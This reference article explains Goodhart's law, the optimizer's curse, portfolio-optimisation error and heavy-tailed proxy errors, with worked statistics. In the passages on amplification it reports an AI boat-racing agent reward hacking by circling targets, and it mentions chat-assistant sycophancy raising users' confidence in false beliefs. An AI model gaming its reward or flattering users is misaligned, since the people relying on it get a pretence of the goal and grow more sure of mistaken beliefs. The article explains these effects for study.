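# How optimisation tools and automated systems amplify flawed assumptions

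## Goodhart's law and what it means to amplify an assumption

Optimisation tools search for the option that scores best on some measure. Automated systems apply a rule or model to many cases, usually without a person deciding each one. Both work from assumptions people supply, such as a growth forecast, a rule about who qualifies for a benefit, a belief typed into a chat window, or a decision to treat test scores as a sign of learning. When an assumption is wrong, the tool may pass the mistake on, reduce it, or make matters worse. Economists noticed this worsening in monetary policy in the 1970s, at about the same time as social scientists noticed it in schools and police departments. AI researchers now treat it as a basic difficulty in training machines. Goodhart's law, the best-known name for much of this problem, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once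 somebody uses it for control.

A basketball example from *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), a guide to designing performance measures, illustrates four terms. Height correlates with skill at basketball, so a coach with no time for trials might pick a squad by height. The coach's true goal is a team that plays well. Height is the proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. The premise is the assumption the coach has to make, that the taller of two people is the better player. Optimisation pressure is how hard the coach searches for height. Taking the taller half of one school class is light pressure, and tracking down the five tallest adults in the country is heavy pressure.

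Selecting lightly for height probably helps the coach somewhat. The premise fails under heavy selection because, as Manheim observes, the best players among the very tallest people are unlikely to be the tallest. He adds that taller people tend, other things being equal, to be less well coordinated. The national search therefore gains the coach a lot of height but rather little skill, even though the tape measure is accurate and nobody has cheated.

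### From monetary targets to machines

In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by monetary aggregates, which are broader or narrower totals of the money in an economy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the aggregate whose past relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975, he writes, many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. In Britain the trouble followed a new approach to monetary management that the authorities had adopted in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) Goodhart described the experience of running it as troublesome and sometimes unhappy. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference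 in Sydney in 1975 he offered his law: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

Goodhart meant the remark as a joke and had no deeper analysis behind it. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he notes that he is better known for that one line than for hundreds of academic articles. The evidence of 1975 was also unclear because, as he acknowledges, an oil shock, a property boom and bust and sharply varying interest rates had disturbed the economy in 1973 and 1974. There is also a statistical explanation that requires no change in anybody's behaviour. A bank that picks the aggregate with the best record out of several has probably picked one whose record was partly luck, and the luck will not last. This could explain why the chosen aggregates deteriorated most, but not why they would end up worse than the ones the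 banks had passed over. Goodhart does not specify in his brief recollection which of the two happened.

Goodhart's own explanation is based on incentives. The economist Robert Lucas argued at about the same time that when a government changes how it controls an economy, the people under control change their behaviour too, because they now have a reason to adjust to the target. Goodhart considers this "Lucas critique" the core of his law, but thinks the law is slightly broader because the controllers also respond. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation that they can plainly see.

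Most people know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examination results. The more everyone expects a student to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another. Her wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since it drops his "tend to" and covers any measure. It also encourages readers to think the law is only about people reacting to measurement, which is how *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, defines it. That definition leaves out the coach's problem, because adults do not grow taller in response to being measured.

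Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had formulated a similar law, and Manheim thinks he was probably first. It holds that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. Campbell drew on an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught underachieving children and were paid according to the gains in the children's test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test. He also cited police departments under pressure over clearance rates, the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed.

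Campbell conceded that this evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, the test stopped showing what the children knew, which is the kind of loss Strathern's sentence describes. But the children also lost education because they spent their lessons on the answers to one test, and a better test introduced later would not have given them those lessons back.

Goodhart and Campbell were both concerned with people who learn to game a system. Fifteen years before the Sydney conference, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, described a version of the problem that doesn't involve such people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt on an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared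 such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He wrote that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it is running had better make sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" instead of "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's condition that people cannot easily interfere with the machine matters as much as his warning about giving it the wrong purpose. A slow machine with the wrong purpose might ruin a few crates of bottles before somebody switches it off. Wiener worried about machines that combined a wrong purpose with speed, and he pointed to existing draughts programs that had learned to beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. His gravest example was a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country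 wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

"Goodhart's law" has become one name for several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates into four categories. The paper reserves the term "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimisation itself causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In its model, each possible state of the world *s* has a value on the goal, G(*s*), and a value on the proxy, M(*s*). The "regulator", meaning whoever is in charge, can observe M but not G, and so permits only the states in which M(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* raises the optimisation pressure. The paper warns that its categories do not exactly match what Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed, since neither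 stated his law formally.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. A state with a very high M then probably has a high G, but probably also a lot of noise, so its true value will on average be lower than its score. A firm that hires the applicants with the highest scores on an aptitude test gets some people who are as able as they look and others who were lucky on the test. As a group, they will do somewhat worse at work than the firm would expect from their scores.

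Suppose an applicant's score is their true value plus noise, and the two follow independent bell curves of equal width centred on zero. On average, half of any score is then noise, so an applicant who scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, and an applicant who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the firm searches harder and finds a 4 instead of a 2, the expected overstatement doubles, but the firm still gets a better employee on average. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that any inexact measure produces this kind of overstatement.

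Extremal Goodhart can do more harm. It occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer applies. Sometimes the regulator's model was too simple, like a straight line drawn through the flat part of a curve, and selection reaches the part where the curve bends. Sometimes the relationship itself changes at a boundary. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, wind gauges may read too low in winds above the speed they were designed for, so damage estimates based on the readings will be wrong in the worst storms, when they matter most. Searching harder past the bend in a curve may bring less of the true goal, whereas in the aptitude-test model it always brought more, though less than the scores suggested.

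Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator acts on the system instead of just choosing from it. For example, a developer may use wind measurements to find where windmills would generate the most power, but building a great many windmills in one area alters the wind enough to make the measurements obsolete. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene. The first is a shared cause, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which had contributed to good results on two different tests, and so weakens the link between those results. The second is a step between the goal and the measure, where intervening raises the measure without changing the goal. The third is the measure itself, as when a teacher simply changes the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that none of this requires an initial mistake about the system. The developer was right about the wind but wrongly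 assumed that the relationship between the measurements and power generation would hold after the windmills were built.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Supposedly, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The scheme is said to have left more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the history as doubtful, and the story serves only to name the pattern.

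They also show that an adversary can exploit a proxy even when no reward is on offer. Suppose a research funder accepts proposals with high panel scores, and each score is the proposal's merit plus its polish, which averages zero. A lobbyist promotes proposals for which the benefit to a client multiplied by the polish is high. Across all proposals, this does nothing for the client, because polish is negative as often as positive, so the product favours harmful proposals as readily as helpful ones. The strategy becomes effective once the funder rejects the low scores, because the remaining proposals mostly have positive polish, and the ones the lobbyist promoted among them tend to help the client.

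The four variants often occur together, and the monetary targets of the 1970s may have involved most of them: a choice of aggregate that rewarded luck, an economy outside its usual range, and banks and borrowers who adapted to the new regime. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that all four matter more the harder someone optimises the proxy, so they think the subject is especially pressing in AI.

### What counts as amplifying

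A tool amplifies a flawed assumption if it makes the assumption do more damage, or makes people believe it more firmly, than would happen with no tool or a weaker one. The assumption stays the same in both cases. For example, a coach who believes taller players are better and has one school class to choose from is the baseline for a coach with the same belief and a database of every adult in the country. If we compared a flawed assumption with a correct one instead, every wrong answer would count as amplified. A tool passes a flaw on if it carries it through to the output without enlarging or reducing its effect, and corrects the flaw if it detects it or reduces its effect.

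The size of an error, the loss in the true goal, and people's confidence in the premise are separate quantities, and any of them can grow while the others stay the same. The error is the gap between a premise or output and the truth. The loss is how much less people get of what they wanted. Confidence is how strongly someone believes the premise. In the aptitude-test example, heavier selection doubled the overstatement but still brought in a better employee, so the error grew without a loss. A rule that is wrong about one person in a hundred harms ten people when an office applies it to a thousand, and ten thousand when a computer applies it to a million. The error rate is the same, but the loss is a thousand times larger. Someone with a mistaken belief about a medicine may become more certain of it after talking to a chat assistant, even though the belief is no more wrong than before and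 nobody has yet taken the medicine. Under the definition, a larger loss or greater confidence counts as amplification, while a larger error counts only when it brings one of those with it.

Loss also depends on whose goal is at stake. Manheim remarks that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed a goal that was coherent and understood, while many goals are neither. People want education to produce satisfying lives, employable graduates, curious minds and informed citizens, and a policy may serve one goal at the expense of another. When people disagree about goals, anyone who claims that a tool has amplified a flaw has to specify who is worse off.

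A tool can also pass an error on unchanged or reduce it, rather than amplify it. Suppose someone calculating the area of a room four metres wide enters its length as 5.2 metres instead of 5.0. The calculator gives 20.8 square metres instead of 20, which is 4% too large, just as the length was. Pencil and paper would have given the same result, so the calculator has only passed the error on. If a spreadsheet averages ten readings of the length and one is 10% too high, the average is only 1% too high. The spreadsheet has reduced the error without detecting it.

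Compound growth is less obvious. Suppose that an investment will really grow at 5% a year and someone enters 7%.

| Years | Growth factor at 5% | Growth factor at 7% | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.97 | 21% |
| 20 | 2.65 | 3.87 | 46% |
| 30 | 4.32 | 7.61 | 76% |

After thirty years the projection shows money multiplying by 7.6 instead of 4.3. The error has grown even though the spreadsheet selected nothing, no one gamed it, and its arithmetic is correct. Whether the spreadsheet has amplified the flawed premise depends on what a saver would have done without it. Suppose she wants 100,000 pounds in thirty years and will make a single deposit now. If she trusts the spreadsheet, she deposits about 13,100 pounds, which grows to only about 56,800 at the true rate. If she worked it out in her head instead, she might ignore compounding and reason that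 thirty years at 7% is 210%, so the money roughly triples. She would then deposit about 32,300 pounds and finish with about 139,400. That deposit is larger than the 23,100 she needed, but she reaches her goal because ignoring compounding offsets the overly high rate. Compared with her mental estimate, the spreadsheet amplifies the flaw because it calculates compounding correctly. If she would otherwise have used a printed table of compound interest, the spreadsheet merely passes the flaw on, since the table would have given her the same answer.

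The programmers' proverb "garbage in, garbage out" means that bad inputs lead to bad outputs, but it doesn't address whether the output will be better or worse than the input. The averaged readings came out better than what went in, while the thirty-year projection came out worse. The proverb also suggests that clean inputs would solve the problem, which may not be true for selection. In the regressional model, even when the noise averages exactly zero, so that scores are right on average across all applicants, the scores of the people the firm hires will still be too high.

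Reward hacking is closer to amplification, and the two overlap. The term comes from AI research and refers to a system scoring well in a way its designer did not intend. In 2016 an OpenAI program learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored more by circling through the same three targets than it would have by finishing the race. The flawed assumption was that a higher score meant better racing, and hard optimisation led the program to a case where it did not. Yet hacking can occur without amplification. A boat circling on a researcher's screen does almost no harm and exposes the flawed assumption at once, so in that setting the hack may well help to correct it.

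Amplification can also occur without hacking. Wiener's bottle factory made bottles as productively as possible because its owner had asked it to, and the saver's spreadsheet compounded at 7% because she had entered 7%. Neither machine malfunctioned, and both would pass tests of whether they follow their instructions.

### Four routes

Tools amplify flawed premises in at least four ways. The sorting is this reference's own.

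- Selection: a tool compares many options and favours those on which the premise errs most in their favour, as portfolio optimisers do when they load up on the assets whose returns someone has overestimated.
- Repetition: a system applies one mistaken rule to a great many cases, often before anyone has checked the first of them. The thirty-year projection is a small relative, since the formula applies one wrong rate thirty times, each time to a sum that the earlier rounds have already inflated.
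- Agreement: a tool endorses what its user already believes, a tendency that in chat assistants goes by the name of sycophancy, and the user's confidence rises without any new evidence.
- Feedback: a tool's output changes what people do or record, and the resulting data then seem to confirm the premise that produced the output.

A single system may amplify an assumption in more than one of these ways: selection, repetition, agreement and feedback. Selection is a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's strict sense, because the search itself breaks the link between proxy and goal. Repetition does not obviously qualify, since a rule that was wrong about one person in a hundred on its first day can still be wrong about one in a hundred years later, without any such link breaking. Whether agreement and feedback qualify depends on what the system is optimising, if anything, and on whether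 its own output enters the measure.

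## Why optimisers pick out the errors in their inputs

Anyone who picks the highest of many imperfect estimates should expect some disappointment. A firm that funds the project with the highest estimated value will usually have overrated it, even if the firm's estimates are correct on average across all projects. The same applies to a firm that hires the top scorers on an aptitude test.

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law as it appears to someone making a single choice.

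### How large the overestimate is

*Optimizer's curse*, an online reference entry, reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration. An analyst evaluates three options, each with a true value of zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed (they follow a bell curve), with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, and all of that is error because the options are worth nothing.

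Comparing more options increases the overestimate. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error falls below x, the chance that all *n* errors fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. This is the distribution of the largest error, and it determines that error's average size.

| Options compared | Average error in the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The analyst is equally careful in every row, and only the number of options changes. Each tenfold increase in options adds slightly less than the one before, because very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve.

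If the options' true values differ, the best one can be chosen for its value rather than its error, and the overestimate shrinks, though slowly. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lay a fixed distance apart. With a gap of 1, equal to the standard deviation of the errors, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. With a gap of 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21. The 2006 paper gave these overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the low figures to an error in the simulation.

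### A larger error can come with a better choice

In most real searches the true values vary too, as they did among the job applicants. Suppose again that true values and errors follow independent bell curves centred on zero, each with a variance of 1. Scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the top score among 100 options will be 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Half of that is error, as it was for the applicants, so the winner's true value is about 1.77, compared with an average of zero for an option picked at random.

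With 1,000 options, the winning score rises to about 4.58 and the winning project's true value to 2.29. The overstatement and the true value have both grown, so searching harder has not amplified the flaw.

The firm can still lose money if it uses the inflated score for something other than ranking. Suppose the project that scores 3.55 costs 2 to carry out. The score implies a profit of 1.55, but the firm should expect to lose 0.23. The ranking was as good as the information allowed, but the firm was wrong to treat the winning score as a forecast.

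### Shrinking estimates towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand about options of that kind. Call the true value *v* and the score *s*. Before seeing the score, the analyst believes that *v* follows a bell curve with mean *m* and variance τ², and that the errors have variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of any particular *v* given *s* is proportional to

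exp( −(*v* − *m*)² / 2τ² − (*s* − *v*)² / 2σ² ).

The most probable *v*, which for a bell curve is also the average one, is where the two pulls balance: (*v* − *m*)/τ² = (*s* − *v*)/σ². Solving for *v* gives

adjusted estimate = *m* + (*s* − *m*) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves every score towards the mean. When both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, and the winning score of 3.55 shrinks to 1.77, the correct figure. In the example with three worthless options, τ² is zero, so every estimate shrinks to zero.

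Picking the highest adjusted estimate introduces no new bias if the analyst's prior beliefs are right. The raw scores are correct on average for options with a given true value, which the analyst does not know. The adjusted estimates are correct on average for options with given scores, and the analyst chooses using only those scores. This addresses an objection from a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about the paper, that the analyst has merely produced a new batch of estimates and will again choose the highest.

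Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking if every estimate is equally reliable, but it can when reliability differs. Another commenter on the same post demonstrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. Each label shows the number of coins plus an error, which is the difference between two dice rolls, and also shows how many sides the dice had. One label reads 50 with one-sided dice, so that box certainly contains 50 coins. The other nine have twenty-sided dice, and their labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins.

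Someone who had only the labels could have avoided that box. Even if the nine boxes held identical amounts, twenty-sided dice would give their labels a variance of about 66.5. The labels have a variance of 71.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The shrinkage fraction is 5/71.5, or 0.07. Keeping only that fraction of the gap between 60 and the nine boxes' average of 48.6 gives an estimate of 49.4, slightly less than the certain 50.

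Estimating the prior from the options themselves in this way is a simple version of a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used such an analysis, as did "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", a paper the blogger co-wrote that was published a year after theirs.

The remedy relies on the prior, which is itself an assumption and can be wrong. Suppose the analyst believes that true values have a variance of 4 when it is really 1. The fraction becomes four fifths, and the winning score of 3.55 shrinks only to 2.84, which is still more than one too high. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a forum post about choosing which charities to fund, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand their uncertainty poorly, and that trying to express all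 uncertainty as precise probabilities is a mistake.

The objection is strongest for one-off choices with no comparable cases to learn from. Where an organisation makes many similar estimates, it can check its prior against results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its version of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta Platforms. It also reports that the method did so even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

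### Portfolio optimisers

Investors often use mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, to choose which assets to hold and how much of each. Its inputs are each asset's expected return, its volatility, and its correlation with the other assets. It finds the weights that maximise the portfolio's expected return minus a penalty for risk. The penalty is half the variance of the portfolio's return multiplied by λ, which measures how much the investor dislikes risk.

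Take two funds with the same true expected return, each with a volatility of 20% a year, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The right portfolio is half of each. Now suppose an analyst overestimates one fund's return by *e*. The weight the optimiser gives that fund is

1/2 + *e* / (2λσ²(1 − ρ)),

where σ is the volatility and ρ the correlation. If *e* is one percentage point and λ is 3, the overrated fund gets 92% of the money. By the optimiser's own calculation, the investor is now 0.21 percentage points a year better off than with an even split, after allowing for risk. In reality she is 0.21 points worse off. A person who ignored the estimates and split the money evenly would have been right.

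The formula also shows that the optimiser reacts most to errors about similar assets. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same mistake would move the weight to only 58%, and the loss would be 0.04 points. Closely related funds offer little protection against each other's losses, so a small apparent advantage in return is enough to justify dropping one.

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, blamed this behaviour for investment managers' indifference to mean-variance optimisation, a theoretically attractive tool. He wrote that the method's major problem was "its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". He argued that, without constraints on the weights, it can do worse than putting equal amounts in every asset. In *Efficient Asset Management* (1998), he rewrote the programmers' proverb as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage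 out".

Michaud objected to feeding raw estimates into the optimiser as if they were facts. But he wrote in his 1989 article that the tool handles clients' constraints and uses information better than many ad hoc methods, and that carefully adjusting the inputs and setting sensible limits on the weights could make it more useful.

An example in Advisor.ca, a trade publication for Canadian financial advisers, shows how much a small error can change the optimal portfolio. The optimiser uses twenty estimated quantities, and nineteen of them are exactly right. If the analyst overestimates the expected return on Canadian shares by half a percentage point, the optimiser puts 45% of the portfolio in them, compared with 2% if the analyst underestimates it by the same amount. Nobody can estimate expected returns nearly that accurately. According to the article, the 95% confidence interval for the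 extra return on US shares, using data from 1927 to 2010, runs from roughly 3.5% to 12.1% a year.

### Kritzman's objection and Michaud's reply

Mark Kritzman challenged this view in *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?* (2006) and, according to Michaud, called it hype. His first example divides money among the stock markets of eight countries with nearly identical expected returns. Errors can change the weights a lot, but the assets are such close substitutes that the resulting portfolio should behave much like the correct one. His second example uses four indices with very different estimates, so a small error should hardly change the weights.

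*Error Maximization*, a chapter of *A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation*, defends the same position. It agrees with critics that an optimiser will by construction put too much money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated, and that adding asset classes usually makes the problem worse. But it argues that the damage is small in most cases, particularly when the investor is dividing money among broad asset classes.

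Kritzman's argument about close substitutes works well only if the size of the optimiser's bets is limited. Take the two funds again, but with a correlation of 0.99. If the investor can bet against a fund by holding a negative amount of it, an error of one percentage point leads the optimiser to put 467% of her money in the overrated fund and minus 367% in the other, which costs her about 2.1 points a year. If she bans negative holdings, the optimiser puts everything in the overrated fund, which costs her only 0.03 points a year because the two funds are almost interchangeable.

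National stock markets are less alike than those two funds, so even a ban on negative holdings may leave room for costly mistakes. Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman's paper, tested this by simulation. He treated Kritzman's returns and correlations as the true values and generated artificial sixty-month histories from them. He then optimised portfolios on the estimates from each history and scored those portfolios against the true values. The figures below show annual utility, meaning return after a penalty for risk, for the eight-country example. A higher λ again means a greater dislike of risk.

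| Portfolio | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised with perfect inputs | 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Equal weights | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Optimised with estimated inputs, on average | 3.4 | 1.3 | −2.0 |

Perfect inputs would have improved on equal weighting by 0.1 to 0.8, but estimated inputs left the investor 1.1 to 2.1 worse off than equal weighting. The potential gain was small because the eight markets had such similar expected returns, and the loss from estimation errors was several times larger. In the four-index example, Michaud found that estimation errors substantially reduced utility and left the optimiser about level with equal weighting.

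*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that equal weighting only seems better than optimisation because researchers estimate expected returns from short, rolling periods, which often produce implausible forecasts. Using longer records, the paper found that optimised portfolios usually outperformed equally weighted ones, even with naive inputs.

A simple calculation supports both sides to some extent. Suppose an investor knows all the risks exactly, sets no limits on the weights, and estimates expected returns for *N* assets from *T* years of data. Her errors will cost her an average of (*N* − 1)/(2λ*T*) a year. If λ is 3 and she has ten years of data, that is about 1.7 percentage points a year with two assets and 40 points with 25. Reducing the 25-asset loss to one point would take 400 years of data. Longer records help, as Kritzman and colleagues say, but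 a large number of assets would require impossibly long ones, and expected returns would have to stay the same throughout. Limits on the weights would reduce these losses, as the two nearly identical funds showed.

Michaud has a commercial interest in the dispute. He is chief executive of New Frontier Advisors, and his reply to Kritzman recommends Michaud optimisation as a refinement. This method, which Michaud and Michaud (2007) call a resampling solution in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization*, averages the portfolios that an optimiser produces from many simulated versions of the inputs. *When Michaud Optimization Fails*, a paper from his firm, reports that a 2003 test by Markowitz and Nilufer Usmen found the method better on average than ordinary optimisation in all thirty cases. In the firm's simplified replication, however, it did worse about 30% of the time. Anyone could repeat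 Michaud's simulation from his description, so his commercial interest does not invalidate it. That interest is still a reason to notice his choice of sixty months, although he took the figure from an earlier study.

### When a harder search gives a worse result

The overrated fund left the investor worse off than using no optimiser, whereas searching more projects always improved the firm's choice. To explain the difference, *Constructing Goodhart*, another forum post, looks for a simple model in which optimising for almost the right thing produces worse results than not optimising. It argues that adding unrelated noise of roughly constant size to the true value does not produce this result. The option with the highest score will tend to have both a high true value and a lot of favourable noise, so it is still worth finding.

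*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a more mathematical forum post, strengthens this argument. If errors are independent of true values, selecting for high scores never does worse on average than picking at random, whatever the distribution of the errors. An option with a higher true value needs less help from error to pass any given threshold, so it is never less likely to pass.

But beating a random choice is a low standard for someone deciding whether to search 100 options or 1,000. Independent noise can lead the larger search to a worse option if the noise is occasionally enormous.

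The earlier example of the firm, whose true values and ordinary errors both have a variance of 1, shows how if each option also has a 0.1% chance of a measurement glitch. A glitch raises the score by a large amount that varies widely and is always bigger than any real difference between options. If at least one option has a glitch, the one with the largest glitch wins, and its true value is zero on average because glitches occur at random. If no option has a glitch, the result is the same as before. The winner's average true value is therefore its average without glitches multiplied by the chance that there are none, which is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of options.

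| Options | Chance of no glitch | True value of winner if no glitch | Average true value of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 2.72 | almost 0 |

The result improves up to somewhere between 100 and 200 options and then gets worse, so that searching 1,000 options gives a poorer result than searching ten. Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds only about 0.5 to the true value when there is no glitch. But a glitch affects one measurement in a thousand, so the chance that one decides the search rises from about 10% to 63%.

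The glitch case is amplification in the full sense, because a larger search leaves the firm with a worse option than a smaller one would have. Simple shrinkage does not help, since it shrinks every score by the same fraction and leaves the glitched option on top. A Bayesian who knew about glitches would do much better, because she would treat a score of 50 as almost certainly a glitch and therefore no evidence of quality. If the firm discarded every score above 8, for example, it could search 10,000 options and still get a true value of about 2.7.

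### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. Bell curves have light tails. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that, among values at least four standard deviations above a bell curve's average, fewer than 1% are five or more above. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. For example, if the chance of an error above some size is inversely proportional to the square of that size, errors above 20 are a quarter as common as errors above 10, and errors above 2,000 are a quarter as common as errors above 1,000.

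This changes the most likely explanation for a very high score. If values and errors both have light tails, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score usually comes from a fairly good option with a moderate error in its favour. If only the errors have heavy tails, the score more likely comes from a single huge error, and the option's true value is probably ordinary. The glitches give the firm's errors a heavy tail over the range of scores it searches.

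Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about errors that are independent of true values. If the errors have lighter tails than an exponential curve, as in a bell curve, and true values have no upper limit, then ever stricter selection raises the expected true value without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values have sufficiently lighter ones, ever stricter selection eventually brings the expected true value back to what it would be without selection. Kwa and colleagues call this second result catastrophic because optimising has achieved nothing.

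*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart effect, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign effect.

| Effect | What stricter selection on the proxy does | Example with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
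| Benign | The proxy says less and less about which top scorer is best, but the true value keeps rising | Values and errors both follow bell curves |
| Weak | The true value stops improving before it reaches its maximum | Values lie between 0 and 1, errors are exponential |
| Strong | The true value falls | Values lie between 0 and 1, errors follow a power law |

The two papers define weak and strong effects differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect strong when the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formal definition requires the true value to fall to its lowest possible level in the limit. The glitch example is strong by the first definition, because the true value falls as the number of options grows from 100 to 10,000, but weak by the second, because the true value ends up only as low as the average.

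When errors follow a power law, the correlation can turn negative even though errors are independent of values. A poor option needs a bigger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, and the larger the minimum error needed, the further power-law errors above that minimum tend to exceed it. Among options that pass, the poor ones therefore have higher scores on average. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculation for this case, the true value first rises with selection, then falls sharply, and finally returns to its level without selection.

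How narrowly one can safely select with a proxy depends heavily on the tails of its errors. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, which most people would consider excellent. With power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that choosing more narrowly than the top 14% may already do harm. They calculate that the correlation would have to be 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, their formula implies that the 0.99 proxy stays useful until the selection reaches roughly one option in fifty billion.

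Whether heavy-tailed errors are a problem depends on how they compare with the differences in true value between options. If true values have much heavier tails than the errors, the highest scores mostly belong to exceptional options, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the proxy becomes an excellent guide among those options.

### Errors that depend on the option

Independence is often unrealistic. *Constructing Goodhart* gives the example of a nail factory that managers judge by the number of nails it makes. If its nails are absurdly large at first, a smaller mould will increase both their number and their usefulness. Once such easy improvements run out, the factory is at a Pareto optimum, where it cannot improve one thing without making another worse. From then on, it can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker, and eventually useless. The post suggests that most real organisations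 are already near such a point, so judging them by a single measure will soon start to do damage.

A commenter illustrates this with geometry. Someone wants to maximise *x* + *y*, where *x*² + *y*² can be at most 2, but can only measure *x*. The best choice is *x* = *y* = 1, for a total of 2. Maximising *x* alone gives *x* = 1.41 and *y* = 0, for a total of 1.41. Raising *x* from the middle of the circle increases the total, but moving from the best point to the one with the highest *x* reduces it by nearly 30%. The measurement of *x* is exact, so the loss comes entirely from leaving *y* out of the proxy.

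When errors depend on the true value, selection can also do worse than random choice, which cannot happen with independent errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which stricter selection lowers the true value of the selected options without limit, even though errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. This happens because the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, so more of the highest scores come from them as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example in which large errors occur mostly where the true value is small, and selection drives the true value to its minimum of zero.

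Dependence between the goal and the error is less harmful when both follow bell curves. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* that of the error and *c* their covariance, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that selecting for scores above a high threshold *m* yields a true value of about *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With variances of 1 and no covariance, this is half the score, as before. Selection does harm only if *a* + *c* is negative, which means the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated across all options, and anybody who checked the proxy on ordinary data would notice. The same check can miss heavy tails, since a pilot study of 100 options has a 90% chance of containing none of the glitches that would ruin a search of 10,000.

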